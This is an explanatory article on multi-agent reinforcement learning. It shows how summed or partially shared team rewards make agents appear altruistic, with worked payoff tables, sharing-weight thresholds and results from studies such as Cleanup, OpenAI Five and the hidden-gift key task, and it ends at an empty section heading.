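# Shared team rewards as a hidden source of apparent altruism in agent training

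## What do "shared reward" and "altruism" mean in agent training?

Researchers who train several learning agents together often give every agent the same reward, computed from what the whole team achieves. This shared team reward is a practical way to get agents to cooperate. It also changes how helping a teammate affects the helper's own reward, so agents can look altruistic to someone who watches only their behaviour.

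Suppose two agents, A and B, collect food pellets in a grid world, a simulated floor of square cells. Five pellets lie behind a door that B cannot open, and the switch for the door is on A's side. A passes by two pellets it could have collected and stands on the switch, and B goes through and eats the five. At the end of the run, A has one pellet and B has eight. An experimenter watching the recording calls A's behaviour altruistic. But both agents were trained with the same reward, the total number of pellets they collected together. If A had ignored the switch, each agent would have ended with three pellets, and the reward would have been six instead of nine.

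A similar case appears in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), where an "altruistic agent" learns to operate a door switch so that a "leader agent" can pass through and reach its target. The training was different, though. In a related task where the leader forages for apples, the altruistic agent got no reward for apples and learned only by optimising for the leader's choice, meaning the options open to the leader. Two agents can therefore open the same door, and both be called altruistic, after quite different training.

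### Rewards, returns and games with several learners

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each time step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over time with later ones discounted. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, give the standard form, which for rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on comes to:

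expected return = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a pellet ten steps away is worth about a third as much as one available now. An agent can therefore learn to pass up a small reward for a larger one soon afterwards, which is not generosity.

Q-learning estimates the return that follows each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every reward. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network directly so that actions with high returns become more likely. Both methods use reward to distinguish good actions from bad ones, so if the reward is a team total, the update does not depend on which agent collected the pellets.

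With several learners, the setting becomes a Markov game. Each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions, so one agent's reward can depend on what another does. Du and colleagues classify these games by their rewards. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

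Whether a game is mixed-motive or fully cooperative depends on the rewards, which the experimenter sets. With the same walls, switches and food, the door world is a mixed-motive game if A and B each learn from their own pellets, and a fully cooperative one if both learn from their combined total.

Mixed-motive games often contain social dilemmas, where each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses two examples, each with five agents in a grid world. In Cleanup, an agent gets one point for every apple it collects in an orchard. Apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and stop growing once the pollution passes a threshold. An agent can clean the river only from close by, so it has to leave the orchard and its apples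 to the others. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back only near other apples. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains a point immediately but permanently destroys the patch.

Learning alone does not get agents out of such dilemmas. In Cleanup, the selfish populations in the experiment never learned to keep the river clean, and their collective return stayed near zero. In HarvestPatch, they could not reliably avoid over-harvesting.

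### Task payoff and training reward

An agent's task payoff is what the agent itself gains or loses in the environment, before any pooling with other agents' gains. Its training reward is the number the learning algorithm uses to reinforce its behaviour. In the door world, A's task payoff was one pellet and its training reward was nine.

Social psychology makes a similar distinction in interdependence theory, which explains behaviour by how people's outcomes depend on one another. The theory separates the "given matrix", the payoffs set by a game's rules, from the "effective matrix", the same outcomes as a player values them. It holds that players act on the effective matrix, and it calls the change from the given matrix to the effective one an "outcome transformation". McKee and colleagues apply this to learning agents. The environment's reward corresponds to the given matrix, and the quantity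 that the algorithm maximises corresponds to the effective one. Standard reinforcement learning has no transformation, so the two are the same. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) likewise defines an "effective reward" for each agent, separate from the game's payoff matrix.

The analogy is limited because people bring their own transformation to the game, whereas the experimenter writes an agent's transformation into the reward function.

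The door world shows what a transformation can do. Suppose now that each agent has a switch that opens a door for the other. Each collects three pellets if nobody touches a switch. Opening the other's door costs an agent two pellets and brings the other agent five. The given matrix, with A's task payoff first and B's second, is then:

| Task payoff (A, B) | B opens A's door | B only forages |
|---|---|---|
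| **A opens B's door** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A only forages** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B opens A's door, A gets eight pellets by foraging and six by helping. If B only forages, A gets three by foraging and one by helping. Either way, A gets two fewer pellets by helping, and the same holds for B. But each agent gets six pellets if both help and only three if both forage, so this is a social dilemma, specifically a prisoner's dilemma.

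Now let the experimenter train both agents on the sum. Each cell of the effective matrix holds the total of the cell above, once for each agent:

| Training reward (A, B) | B opens A's door | B only forages |
|---|---|---|
| **A opens B's door** | 12, 12 | 9, 9 |
| **A only forages** | 9, 9 | 6, 6 |

Opening the door now raises A's reward by three whatever B does, from nine to twelve or from six to nine. In the first table, the same act lowered A's reward by two. The second table therefore has no dilemma, although the pellets fall exactly as they did before.

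Summing is only one way to transform rewards. McKee and colleagues illustrate an altruistic transformation, which replaces a player's payoff with the other player's, and a competitive one, which uses the player's own payoff minus the other's. In the pellet game, the altruistic version gives A six or eight for opening the door and one or three for foraging. The competitive version gives A zero or minus seven for opening the door and seven or zero for foraging. A summed reward lies between these extremes because it counts A's pellets and B's equally.

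Researchers tend to name such settings after motives. McKee and colleagues compute an angle from the ratio of the other agents' average reward to an agent's own reward. They give each agent a target angle and subtract a penalty from its reward when its actual angle differs from the target. They call agents with a target of 0° "individualistic", 45° "prosocial" and 90° "altruistic". An "altruistic" agent still earns a point for every apple it picks, before any penalty is subtracted.

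*Be Considerate* (2021) uses stronger wording. A grid-world agent has to fetch a package with a key and then leave the key somewhere, and other agents may need the key later. The experimenters change only the second of two weights in the agent's reward function. With both weights at 1, the agent leaves the key at the nearest spot. With the second weight at 5, it carries the key to a room where 80% of the possible future users can use it, and the paper says the agent "cares more about the other agents". At 25, it "incurs some personal hardship" and takes the key to a distant common area that serves everyone.

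A weight on other agents' payoffs can also represent dependence rather than kindness. In *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a training platform for agents that both compete and cooperate, each agent's reward is its private payoff plus a weighted sum of the other agents' payoffs. Each weight measures how tightly two agents' operations depend on each other, as with a software platform and its outside developers. Two nearly independent agents get a low weight "even if they are in principle benevolent toward each other".

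### Three senses of altruism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* finds so many uses of "altruism" across philosophy, biology and the social sciences that it compares the literature to the Tower of Babel. Three of these uses matter for trained agents.

Behavioural altruism is an act that lowers the actor's own task payoff and raises another's, whatever the motive. Clavien and Chapuisat (2013), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, add the condition that the agent must have no foreseeable way of getting a compensating benefit. This condition is hard to apply to trained agents because compensation could be counted in task payoff or in training reward, so anyone who keeps it has to specify which one counts. In the opening case, A gets no pellets back for opening the door, but in training reward it recovers the two pellets it gave up and gains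 three more. Without the condition, A's act is behaviourally altruistic if costs and benefits are measured in task payoff.

A trait is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it lowers its bearer's reproductive success and raises that of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the sterile workers of ant and bee colonies as the extreme case, since they leave no offspring and spend their lives caring for the queen's. The definition doesn't depend on intentions, which ants presumably lack. The entry includes a table like the pellet game's, but measured in offspring. Two altruists have eleven each, two selfish organisms have five each, and in a mixed pair the altruist has none and its partner has twenty. Artificial agents can be altruistic in this sense only if training copies some policies and discards others, so that a policy has something like descendants.

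Psychological altruism concerns motives. On the standard philosophical account, a person acts altruistically when they act on an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being, meaning a desire they don't hold merely as a means to something else. Wanting to walk to Main Street because the best espresso is there is an instrumental desire, while wanting a friend's pain to stop, with no further end in mind, is an ultimate one. Concern for another person's good for its own sake is called an other-regarding motive.

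An altruistic act need not involve any sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of a man too ill to use his theatre ticket, who calls the box office so that somebody else can have the seat. He loses nothing, and his act can still be purely altruistic. An altruistic act can also have a self-interested motive. A driver who slows down near playing children may care about the children and also want to avoid prosecution.

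In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson separated the evolutionary question about altruism from the psychological one. Their *Summary of 'Unto Others'* (2000) explains that the book defends group selection as a real cause of evolution and, in its second part, asks whether human beings have ultimate motives concerning the well-being of others. In one of their examples, natural selection might well give parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Such parents are altruists in the psychological sense but typically not in the evolutionary sense, because helping their offspring increases their own reproductive success.

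On the standard account, whether a desire is altruistic depends on what it is for, not on where it came from. Piccinini and Schulz (2019), whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, think the origin matters too. They count reward-based learning among the egoistic ways of acquiring a desire, because the learner has the desire only as a result of having benefited from it. They still classify a desire for another's well-being acquired this way as altruistic, but "non-classically" so. Neither account rules out altruism by definition in an agent that learned from reward.

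The agent at the door is altruistic in the behavioural sense. The evolutionary sense does not apply, since no policy in that experiment has descendants, and whether the agent is altruistic in the psychological sense remains open. Confusion arises when an observer sees A lose pellets for B's benefit and concludes that A cares about B, because the act increased A's training reward whether or not A cares. Concluding that A does not care about B would also require evidence beyond the reward.

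## How does a summed team reward make helping pay?

When A opened the door for B in the opening case, it gave up two pellets, B gained five, and the reward that both agents trained on rose by three. The same subtraction applies to any act of help. Suppose that helping costs the helper c in task payoff, gives one teammate b, and changes nothing for anyone else. If each agent trains on its own task payoff, helping changes the helper's training reward by −c. If the experimenter trains every agent on the sum of the team's task payoffs, the sum includes the teammate's gain as well as the helper's loss. Helping then changes the helper's training reward by

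b − c

An agent that learns to maximise the sum will therefore help whenever b is greater than c.

Take c = 1 and b = 3, and let A and B collect two pellets each when nobody helps. If A helps, A ends with one pellet and B with five.

| A's training reward | A does not help | A helps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own pellets | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum of both agents' pellets | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Mean of both agents' pellets | 2 | 3 | +1 |

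The mean is the sum divided by the number of agents N, so helping changes it by (b − c)/N. This has the same sign as b − c, and the random variation in the reward shrinks by the same factor. The scale matters only if the reward also includes a term that the experimenter does not divide. For example, if pressing the switch carried a private penalty of 1.5, helping would still raise the helper's reward under the sum (2 − 1.5 = 0.5) but would lower it under the mean (1 − 1.5 = −0.5).

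A summed reward can also teach an agent to harm its teammate, so the same reward function can make an agent look generous in some situations and ruthless in others. If destroying two of B's pellets lets A collect three more, the sum rises by one, and A learns to destroy them. A also learns to withhold help when it would have to give up three pellets for B to gain two, because that lowers the sum.

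Other ways of scoring a team favour other kinds of help. In *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (2025), four agents forage on a 16 × 16 grid and can give food to one another. At the end, every agent receives the same group score, which is the minimum, mean or maximum of the four amounts collected, depending on the condition. Suppose the agents hold 6, 4, 4 and 1 items, and the richest gives one item to the poorest. The gift raises everyone's reward from 1 to 2 under the minimum, leaves it at 3.75 under the mean and lowers it from 6 to 5 under the maximum. Under the maximum, the poorest agent would do better to give its only item to the richest.

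In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained agents with b-and-c payoffs. In one version, 30 agents formed five teams of six. In each encounter, an agent was told its partner's team and then chose whether to cooperate, which lowered its own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by b. Each agent's training reward was its team's mean payoff. The agents quickly learned to cooperate with teammates at both b = 2 and b = 5, as the subtraction predicts.

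Towards members of other teams, they defected when b was 2 and cooperated when b was 5. The subtraction does not explain the cooperation, because a gift to another team lowers the giver's team reward and brings nothing back in that encounter. But the encounters repeat, and partners see only a team label, so one agent's conduct can affect how the other team later treats all six members. Radke and colleagues describe the resulting policies as "reciprocally pro-social". If reciprocity is the explanation, this help also increases the helper's training reward, but later and indirectly.

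### One learning step

Reinforcement learning does not need to work out b − c in order to act on it. Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters, written θ, in a direction that Du and colleagues give as

E[ Q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after that action. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the action more likely. Each action therefore shifts the parameters in the direction that makes it more likely, and the shift is larger for actions with higher expected returns.

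To follow one update, let A's policy have a single parameter θ, with a probability of helping of 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, A helps half the time. With the payoffs in the table and the summed reward, an update goes as follows:

1. A reaches the switch and draws an action at random. This time it helps.
2. A collects one pellet and B collects five. The training code adds them up and gives A a reward of 6.
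3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, the average reward under the current policy, which is 5. The result is +1, so the action went better than average.
4. The algorithm multiplies this +1 by the slope of the log-probability of helping, which is 0.5 here, and by a learning rate of 0.1. It adds the product, 0.05, to θ, and the probability of helping rises from 0.5 to about 0.512.

If A had not helped, its reward would have been 4, one below the baseline. The slope for that action is −0.5, and −1 times −0.5 is again +0.5, so θ would have risen by the same amount. Repeated such updates raise the probability of helping from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 65 steps on average.

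If the reward is A's own pellets, it is either 1 or 2, and the baseline is 1.5. Whichever action A takes, θ falls by 0.025, which lowers the probability of helping to about 0.494. If the reward is the mean, θ rises by 0.025, half as much as it rises with the sum.

B's five pellets enter A's update only as part of the number 6. The update would be the same if the switch had dropped them into an account with no owner. A therefore doesn't need a model of what B wants, or even of B as another agent, though a large network may still develop one during training.

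*Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) compares individual and shared rewards in a less trivial task, a simulated hunt in which one, two or three predators chase one prey across an open area. Each predator trained its own network and treated the other predators as part of the environment. Under the individual reward, only the predator that caught the prey received anything, while under the shared reward every predator received the reward for any catch.

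Predators that could accelerate at least as well as the prey caught it almost every time even when hunting alone, so cooperation could help little. Tsutsui and colleagues therefore focused on predators with 80% of the prey's acceleration, which rarely succeeded alone. They mapped where each agent spent its time over 1,000 episodes and compared the predators' maps with the prey's. When two predators had individual rewards, their maps' correlations with the prey's were 0.83 and 0.78, so both predators followed the prey. With a shared reward, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.01. One predator still chased, while the other stayed in a different part of the area and acted as a "blocker". In one example pair of hunts from the same starting positions, the individually rewarded predators failed within the 30-second limit, while the predators with the shared reward caught the prey in three seconds.

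Chimpanzees and lions also divide a hunt into chasers and blockers, and biologists have often taken this as a sign of advanced cognition, including theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. The predators in the simulation had no explicit mechanism for theory of mind. The shared reward is enough to explain why blocking became worthwhile, since a blocker received as much for a teammate's catch as for its own. But three predators on individual rewards also succeeded far more often than three independent hunters should, so sharing was not the only source of teamwork. The maps also don't show how many catches of its own, if any, a blocker gave up, so blocking may have been a division of labour that involved no sacrifice.

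### Giving up one's own success

When an act helps several teammates, a summed reward changes by −c + b₁ + b₂ + …, where c is the helper's loss and each b is one teammate's gain. Even a complete sacrifice can therefore increase the summed reward.

Suppose five agents each work on a question, and each has a 0.2 chance of answering correctly. The experimenter rewards every agent with the team's total number of correct answers, which is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 on average. One agent then drops its own question to check the others' work. Its own chance falls to zero, but each teammate's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The expected number of correct answers is now 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the helper's own expected reward has risen too.

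The helper loses its entire expected task payoff of 0.2, but its training reward rises by 0.2 because the other four agents gain 0.1 each. An observer who scored each agent separately would see one agent that never gets an answer right and spends every round on the others' questions. The observer might well call this selfless, although a learner with no concern for the other four would arrive at the same policy. The arithmetic is the same for small networks in a grid world and for language models that developers train on one team outcome.

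In a larger team, each teammate needs to gain less for such a sacrifice to increase the summed reward. With two teammates, the helper in this example would only break even. With four, each teammate has to gain more than 0.05, and with a hundred, more than 0.002.

The calculation also assumes that the helper keeps receiving the reward. If a sacrifice removes an agent from the game, some training code stops that agent's reward immediately, so its return excludes the team's later gains. Other code keeps crediting the agent until the episode ends. This difference can produce opposite behaviour in agents that look identical on screen.

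### Why observers overlook the reward

A recording of the agents shows who moved where, who opened which door and who got the food, but not the reward used in training. That reward is in the training code and, if the researchers describe it, in an equation or a sentence on methods. Descriptions of the behaviour usually come first and reach more people.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents are a well-known case. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained hiders and seekers against each other in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to get over them with ramps. The abstract credits "multi-agent competition" and "the simple objective of hide-and-seek" and does not mention how teammates' rewards are related. Another version of the abstract, titled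 *Emergent tool use from multiagent autocurricula*, mentions a "visibility-based reward function" and "collaborative tool use". OpenAI's web page on the work, *Emergent tool use*, describes the game as "team-based". Radke and colleagues cite the work as a precedent for having teammates share their rewards equally.

A hider might push a box against a door to protect a teammate when it could have been looking for its own hiding place. If the reward is, say, +1 while every hider is out of sight and −1 as soon as a seeker sees any of them, the helper loses reward when its teammate is found. Barricading the teammate's door then protects the helper's reward as directly as barricading its own. Baker and colleagues were studying tool use and how competition leads to new strategies, and they did not present the hiders as altruists. But a viewer who sees only the hiders' behavior cannot tell that each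 hider loses reward when a teammate is seen.

Wording can mislead even when the researchers state the reward in full. Radke and colleagues write in their abstract that agents develop "pro-social policies despite incentives to not cooperate". Those incentives come from a dilemma in which most partners belong to other teams. The formula in the body of the paper shows that the averaged reward already favours cooperating with a teammate.

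A shared reward is hardest to notice when most of each agent's reward is individual. Suppose each agent earns a reward for opening its own door, and the code adds a bonus for everyone once all the doors are open. A log of each agent's "individual reward" will include that bonus, and anyone who remembers only the reward for opening one's own door will misread what the agents do for one another.

Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a task with this structure. Two agents in a small grid world each have a locked door, and they share one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent gets another 1.0 if both doors are opened. An agent that has used the key can drop it, and its partner can then pick it up without knowing that anyone left it there. Malenfant and Richards call this a "hidden gift" and describe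 such gifts as altruistic.

If only the door rewards counted, the giver would gain nothing by dropping the key, but the bonus can raise its reward from 0.5 to 1.5. An agent whose door is already open has no use for the key, so it loses nothing by dropping it, and the act does not count as behavioural altruism. Malenfant and Richards state both parts of the reward, but someone who saw only a video of the two agents would have to guess at the bonus, which is the larger part.

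### When helping pays and agents still do not learn it

Even when a shared reward gives an agent more reward for helping, the agent may not learn to help. The learning algorithm has to detect the effect of one agent's action in a number that depends on everyone's actions. This is the credit assignment problem. Du and colleagues point out that a single team reward does not distinguish between an agent that does something useful and another that gets in the way at the same time.

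The example of five agents answering questions shows how much harder this makes learning. Suppose the helper alternates between working on its own question and helping, and that all answers are independent. If it were rewarded only for its own correct answers, it would need about 16 rounds of each kind before the loss of 0.2 from helping was two standard errors from zero. The team total also varies with the other agents' luck, so the helper would need about 164 rounds of each kind to detect the gain of 0.2 as clearly. The teammates are also learning, so the gain may change before the helper has measured it.

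With a summed team reward, an agent may be rewarded for something a teammate did out of its sight, and the update will then reinforce whatever the agent happened to be doing. It may also lose reward through no fault of its own. *Multi-Agent Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Based on Q-Learning and Speed Transition Matrices* (2025) describes this among traffic lights whose rewards include part of their neighbours' rewards, a partial form of sharing.

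*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem. After one agent learns a useful policy, the second agent's attempts to learn disturb the first and lower the team's reward, so the second learns to do little or nothing. The paper's example is two footballers who are both rewarded for the team's goals. The weaker player's shots have much worse results on average than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

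Their remedy was to have the algorithm learn how to divide up the team's value. Each agent's network estimates a value for each of its possible actions from what that agent has observed. The algorithm adds the agents' values together and trains the total to predict the team's return:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + …

In this formula, hᵢ is what agent i has observed so far and aᵢ is its action. When the total is wrong, the correction passes back through the sum into each agent's network. After training, each agent picks the action its own network values most. Because the team value is a sum, these separate choices also give the highest total. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes the method as assigning credit to each agent according to how well its state and action predict the team's return.

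Even when the value is divided in this way, an agent's share can differ from its own task payoff, because it can include anything that the agent's actions help to predict, such as food that a teammate collects. Checkers, one of the tasks in the 2017 paper, depends on this. A "sensitive" player scores 10 for the team with each apple and −10 with each lemon, while the other player scores only 1 and −1. A wall of lemons separates the players from the apples, so the less sensitive player should eat the lemons in the way and leave the apples to its partner. For each apple it leaves, it gives up 1 point and its partner gains 10, so the team gains 9. To an observer, the less sensitive player appears to eat the lemons so that its partner can have the apples.

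Sunehag and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of seven tasks, for 50,000 episodes a run. Methods with value decomposition did much better than independent agents that learned directly from the team reward, and better than a single learner that controlled both agents. In a task where two agents fetch objects through one narrow corridor, value decomposition did not fully prevent laziness when the agents had separate networks, and agents that shared network weights did better.

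Pooling more agents' rewards does not necessarily help either. Radke and colleagues also trained six agents in Cleanup, where some agents have to leave the apples to clean the river. Agents split into two teams of three or three teams of two earned more than six agents sharing one common reward, although only the common reward counted every agent's apples equally for all six. The researchers found that the smaller teams learned more efficient combinations of roles. Easier credit assignment in smaller teams could explain this, but the comparison does not isolate the cause.

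Malenfant and Richards's key task shows the failure most plainly, because the giver loses nothing by giving up the key. They tested nine algorithms, including value decomposition and two of its successors, and ran each ten times with different random seeds. Every run had 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the environment. By the end, agents trained with any of the nine algorithms opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Under four of the algorithms, the rate of key-dropping fell to exactly zero. Under some of the others, agents learned to open their own doors but then rarely dropped the key.

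Learning to help is difficult partly because a dropped key is worth something only if the partner has already learned to use it. If the partner finds the key and opens its door in 5% of episodes, dropping the key brings the giver 0.05 on average, which is easy to miss beside the 0.5 the giver gets for opening its own door. Dropping the key too early can forfeit that 0.5. The bonus also comes some time after the drop, when the giver may have no record of having dropped the key.

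Malenfant and Richards tried to supply the missing information. When they told the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key, none of the algorithms they retested did better than chance. Telling the agents their own last action helped those trained with a basic policy-gradient method, which then opened both doors much more often than chance, although success varied widely between runs. The more specialised multi-agent methods still failed. The agents that improved had the same reward as before, so the reward cannot have caused their earlier failure to share the key.

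Supplementary experiments, which may not have been peer reviewed, tested the two parts of the reward separately for these more successful agents. The agents never achieved the joint result with only the reward for their own door, and with only the collective reward they sometimes did, but much less often than with both. The reward for an agent's own door probably teaches it to use the key, and giving the key away doesn't help until the partner has learned to use it.

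An agent that idles while its teammates work may be free-riding if rewards are individual, but under a fully shared reward, idling usually lowers its own reward as much as everyone else's. If one of the five agents stops answering and helps nobody, the expected total falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and so does the idler's own reward. Idling benefits the agent only if working carries a private penalty that the experimenter has left out of the shared reward, and that penalty is larger than 0.2. Otherwise, it is more likely that the agent never received a clear enough signal to learn its part, or that its early attempts got in a better teammate's way. Selfishness is also a poor explanation for an agent keeping the key after opening its own door, because the agent gives up the chance of another 1.0 for itself.

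## Does partial reward sharing have the same effect?

Partial sharing has the same effect once the shared part is large enough. Many training schemes let an agent keep much of its own task payoff and mix in some of its teammates'. The sharing weight w is the fraction of an agent's training reward that comes from the others:

training reward = (1 − w) × own task payoff + w × the others' average task payoff

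At w = 0, each agent learns only from its own payoff, and at w = 1, only from the others' payoffs. With two agents, w = 0.5 means each learns from the team's mean payoff.

Suppose again that helping costs the helper c and gives its one teammate b. The helper's training reward then changes by

−(1 − w)c + wb

which is positive when w is greater than c/(b + c). With c = 1 and b = 3, the threshold is 0.25. At w = 0.2, helping lowers the helper's reward by 0.2, and at w = 0.3 it raises it by 0.2. An observer could therefore see one pair of agents that never help and another pair that always do, although their reward functions are almost identical.

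In a team of N agents, a gain of b to one teammate raises the others' average by only b/(N − 1), so the threshold becomes (N − 1)c/(b + (N − 1)c). With five agents and the same c and b, the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the act gives b to every teammate, the threshold drops back to 0.25. A modest sharing weight can therefore be enough to favour work that benefits everyone, such as cleaning the river in Cleanup, but too small to favour helping one teammate.

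### Team spirit

OpenAI used a version of this formula for OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight each other. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the weight "team spirit" and writes it as τ:

training reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × the team's average reward

The average covers all five heroes, including the agent itself. If a hero helps one teammate, its training reward changes by −(1 − τ)c + τ(b − c)/5, which is positive when τ is greater than 5c/(b + 4c). With c = 1 and b = 3, this threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71. It is higher than 0.57 only because a fifth of the team average is the agent's own reward. A team spirit of τ is equivalent to a sharing weight of 0.8τ, so the maximum sharing weight is 0.8.

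The researchers wanted to reach τ = 1, where every hero learns from the success of the whole team. They used lower values early in training because they give each hero a clearer signal about its own fighting skills.

Heroes still shared some rewards when team spirit (τ) was zero, because the researchers gave certain rewards to every hero on the team and others only to the hero that acted. A hero lost 1 point for dying, while all five heroes gained 2.25 points each when the team destroyed one of the enemy's outermost towers. A hero that died bringing down such a tower could therefore still gain a net 1.25 points at τ = 0, before the code subtracted the enemy's gains from the kill. Someone who knew only that τ was zero might mistake the death for self-sacrifice.

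Other researchers have reused team spirit with mixed results. *Megaverse* (2021), which introduced a fast simulator for agents in 3D worlds, raised it from 0 to 1 over the first billion training steps. In all but one task, this either had no effect or made performance worse, which the paper attributes to harder credit assignment. Team spirit did improve results for both two-agent and four-agent teams in a tower-building task, where agents had been competing for rewards.

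### Where the other agent's payoff enters

The simplest scheme is the two-agent formula. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, call an agent "selfish" at w = 0, "fully prosocial" at 0.5 and "selfless" at 1. They mostly avoided weights above 0.5 because an agent with a higher weight can learn to hurt itself without helping the pair. At w = 0.8, for instance, it gains reward by giving up three pellets so that its partner can have one.

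Their main setting, the Stag Hunt, is a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts alone loses reward. In the basic version, joint hunting pays each player 2, and foraging pays 1 whatever the other player does. If hunting alone pays −3, a selfish player should hunt only if it is at least 80% sure that its partner will. At w = 0.5, a player also loses reward when it forages and leaves its partner to hunt alone, so it should hunt if it is at least 40% sure.

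In this game, the prosocial weight can raise the agent's own task payoff. If both players end up hunting, each gets 2 instead of 1, and neither gives anything up. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend prosocial training partly for this reason, even to someone who controls one agent and cares only about its payoff. But in a five-player version where the lowest effort by any player determines the outcome, the players coordinated poorly even when all of them were prosocial. And in a social dilemma, a partner can exploit a prosocial agent.

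For social value orientation, McKee and colleagues give each agent a target angle for the ratio of the others' average reward to its own. They penalise the agent for missing the target, so the others' gains don't simply add to its reward. Suppose A and B have two pellets each, which is an angle of 45°. If A gives up one pellet so that B gains three, the angle rises to 79°. A "prosocial" agent with a target of 45° loses a pellet and is also penalised for being 34° off target, so it has less reason to help than a selfish agent.

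In Cleanup, populations in which every agent had a target of 45° earned an average collective return of 1.1, compared with 563.8 when every target was 90°. Populations with varied targets averaging 75° earned the most, at 1,938.5. When all the agents had 90° targets, which were labelled "altruistic", a small part of the population received most of the reward, and the outcomes were some of the least equal.

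Inequity aversion counts differences. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took it from behavioural economics, where it models people who dislike unequal outcomes. The agent's reward is its own payoff minus two penalties. One is α times the average amount by which others are ahead of it, and the other is β times the average amount by which it is ahead of them. For two agents, this comes to:

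- when the agent is ahead: (1 − β) × own payoff + β × the other's payoff
- when it is behind: (1 + α) × own payoff − α × the other's payoff

An agent that is ahead therefore has an ordinary sharing weight of β. Once it falls behind, the other agent's payoff lowers its reward, so it can gain reward by making the other worse off. Hughes and colleagues informally describe the two penalties as simple models of guilt and envy.

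Both the guilt term and the envy term can produce cooperation. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt term learned to have two members consistently clean the river. In Harvest, where agents have to leave enough apples for regrowth, a single agent with the envy term could sustain the orchard by fining agents that took too much. Each fine reduced its own reward by 1 and the fined agent's by 50, and the group lost much of its reward this way.

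Hughes and colleagues also gave one agent a button that sent all its uneaten apples to an agent in another room. Pressing it could only lower the agent's own payoff. Ordinary learners did not press it, while agents with the guilt term pressed it significantly more often. The guilt term therefore produced behavioural altruism in the strict sense, since pressing the button brought the agent no apples later.

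A more recent variant combines sharing with fairness. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a manuscript with a 2022 conference heading that was posted online in July 2026, use this formula for two agents:

utility = ( a × own return^ρ + (1 − a) × other's return^ρ )^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum with w = 1 − a. Lower values of ρ make an unequal split worth less than an equal split of the same total. In Cleanup, the researchers used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, so each agent gave its partner's return more weight than its own.

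Wei and colleagues compared the combined formula with full pooling in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning tool failed half the time. In nine of ten runs, both agents trained on the combined formula learned to clean. With a pooled reward, one agent cleaned and the other collected apples in all ten runs, and the pair earned about 42% less. Wei and colleagues call the agent that did not clean a "free rider", although pooling gave it the same training reward as the cleaner. Their results in Harvest were in the same direction but come from a single random seed.

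These schemes can differ in whether they reward the same act. The table shows how A's reward changes when A gives up one pellet and B gains three, both when they start equal and when A starts well ahead. For simplicity, it treats the act as a single step.

| Scheme | From A = 2, B = 2 | From A = 8, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −1 + 4w | −1 + 4w |
| Target angle of 45° | −1, and a larger penalty | −1, and a smaller penalty |
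| Inequity aversion | −1 − 4α | −1 + 4β |
| Altruism and fairness (a = 0.3, ρ = 0.2) | +1.25 | +2.38 |

From the equal start, a weighted sum with w above 0.25 rewards A for helping, while inequity aversion penalises A for falling behind. When A is ahead, inequity aversion rewards helping if β is above 0.25. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a β of only 0.05, but this is not directly comparable with the 0.25 threshold. Their agents compared running totals of recent rewards, so a lead slightly reduced an agent's reward at every step until the lead faded.

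### Gifts between agents

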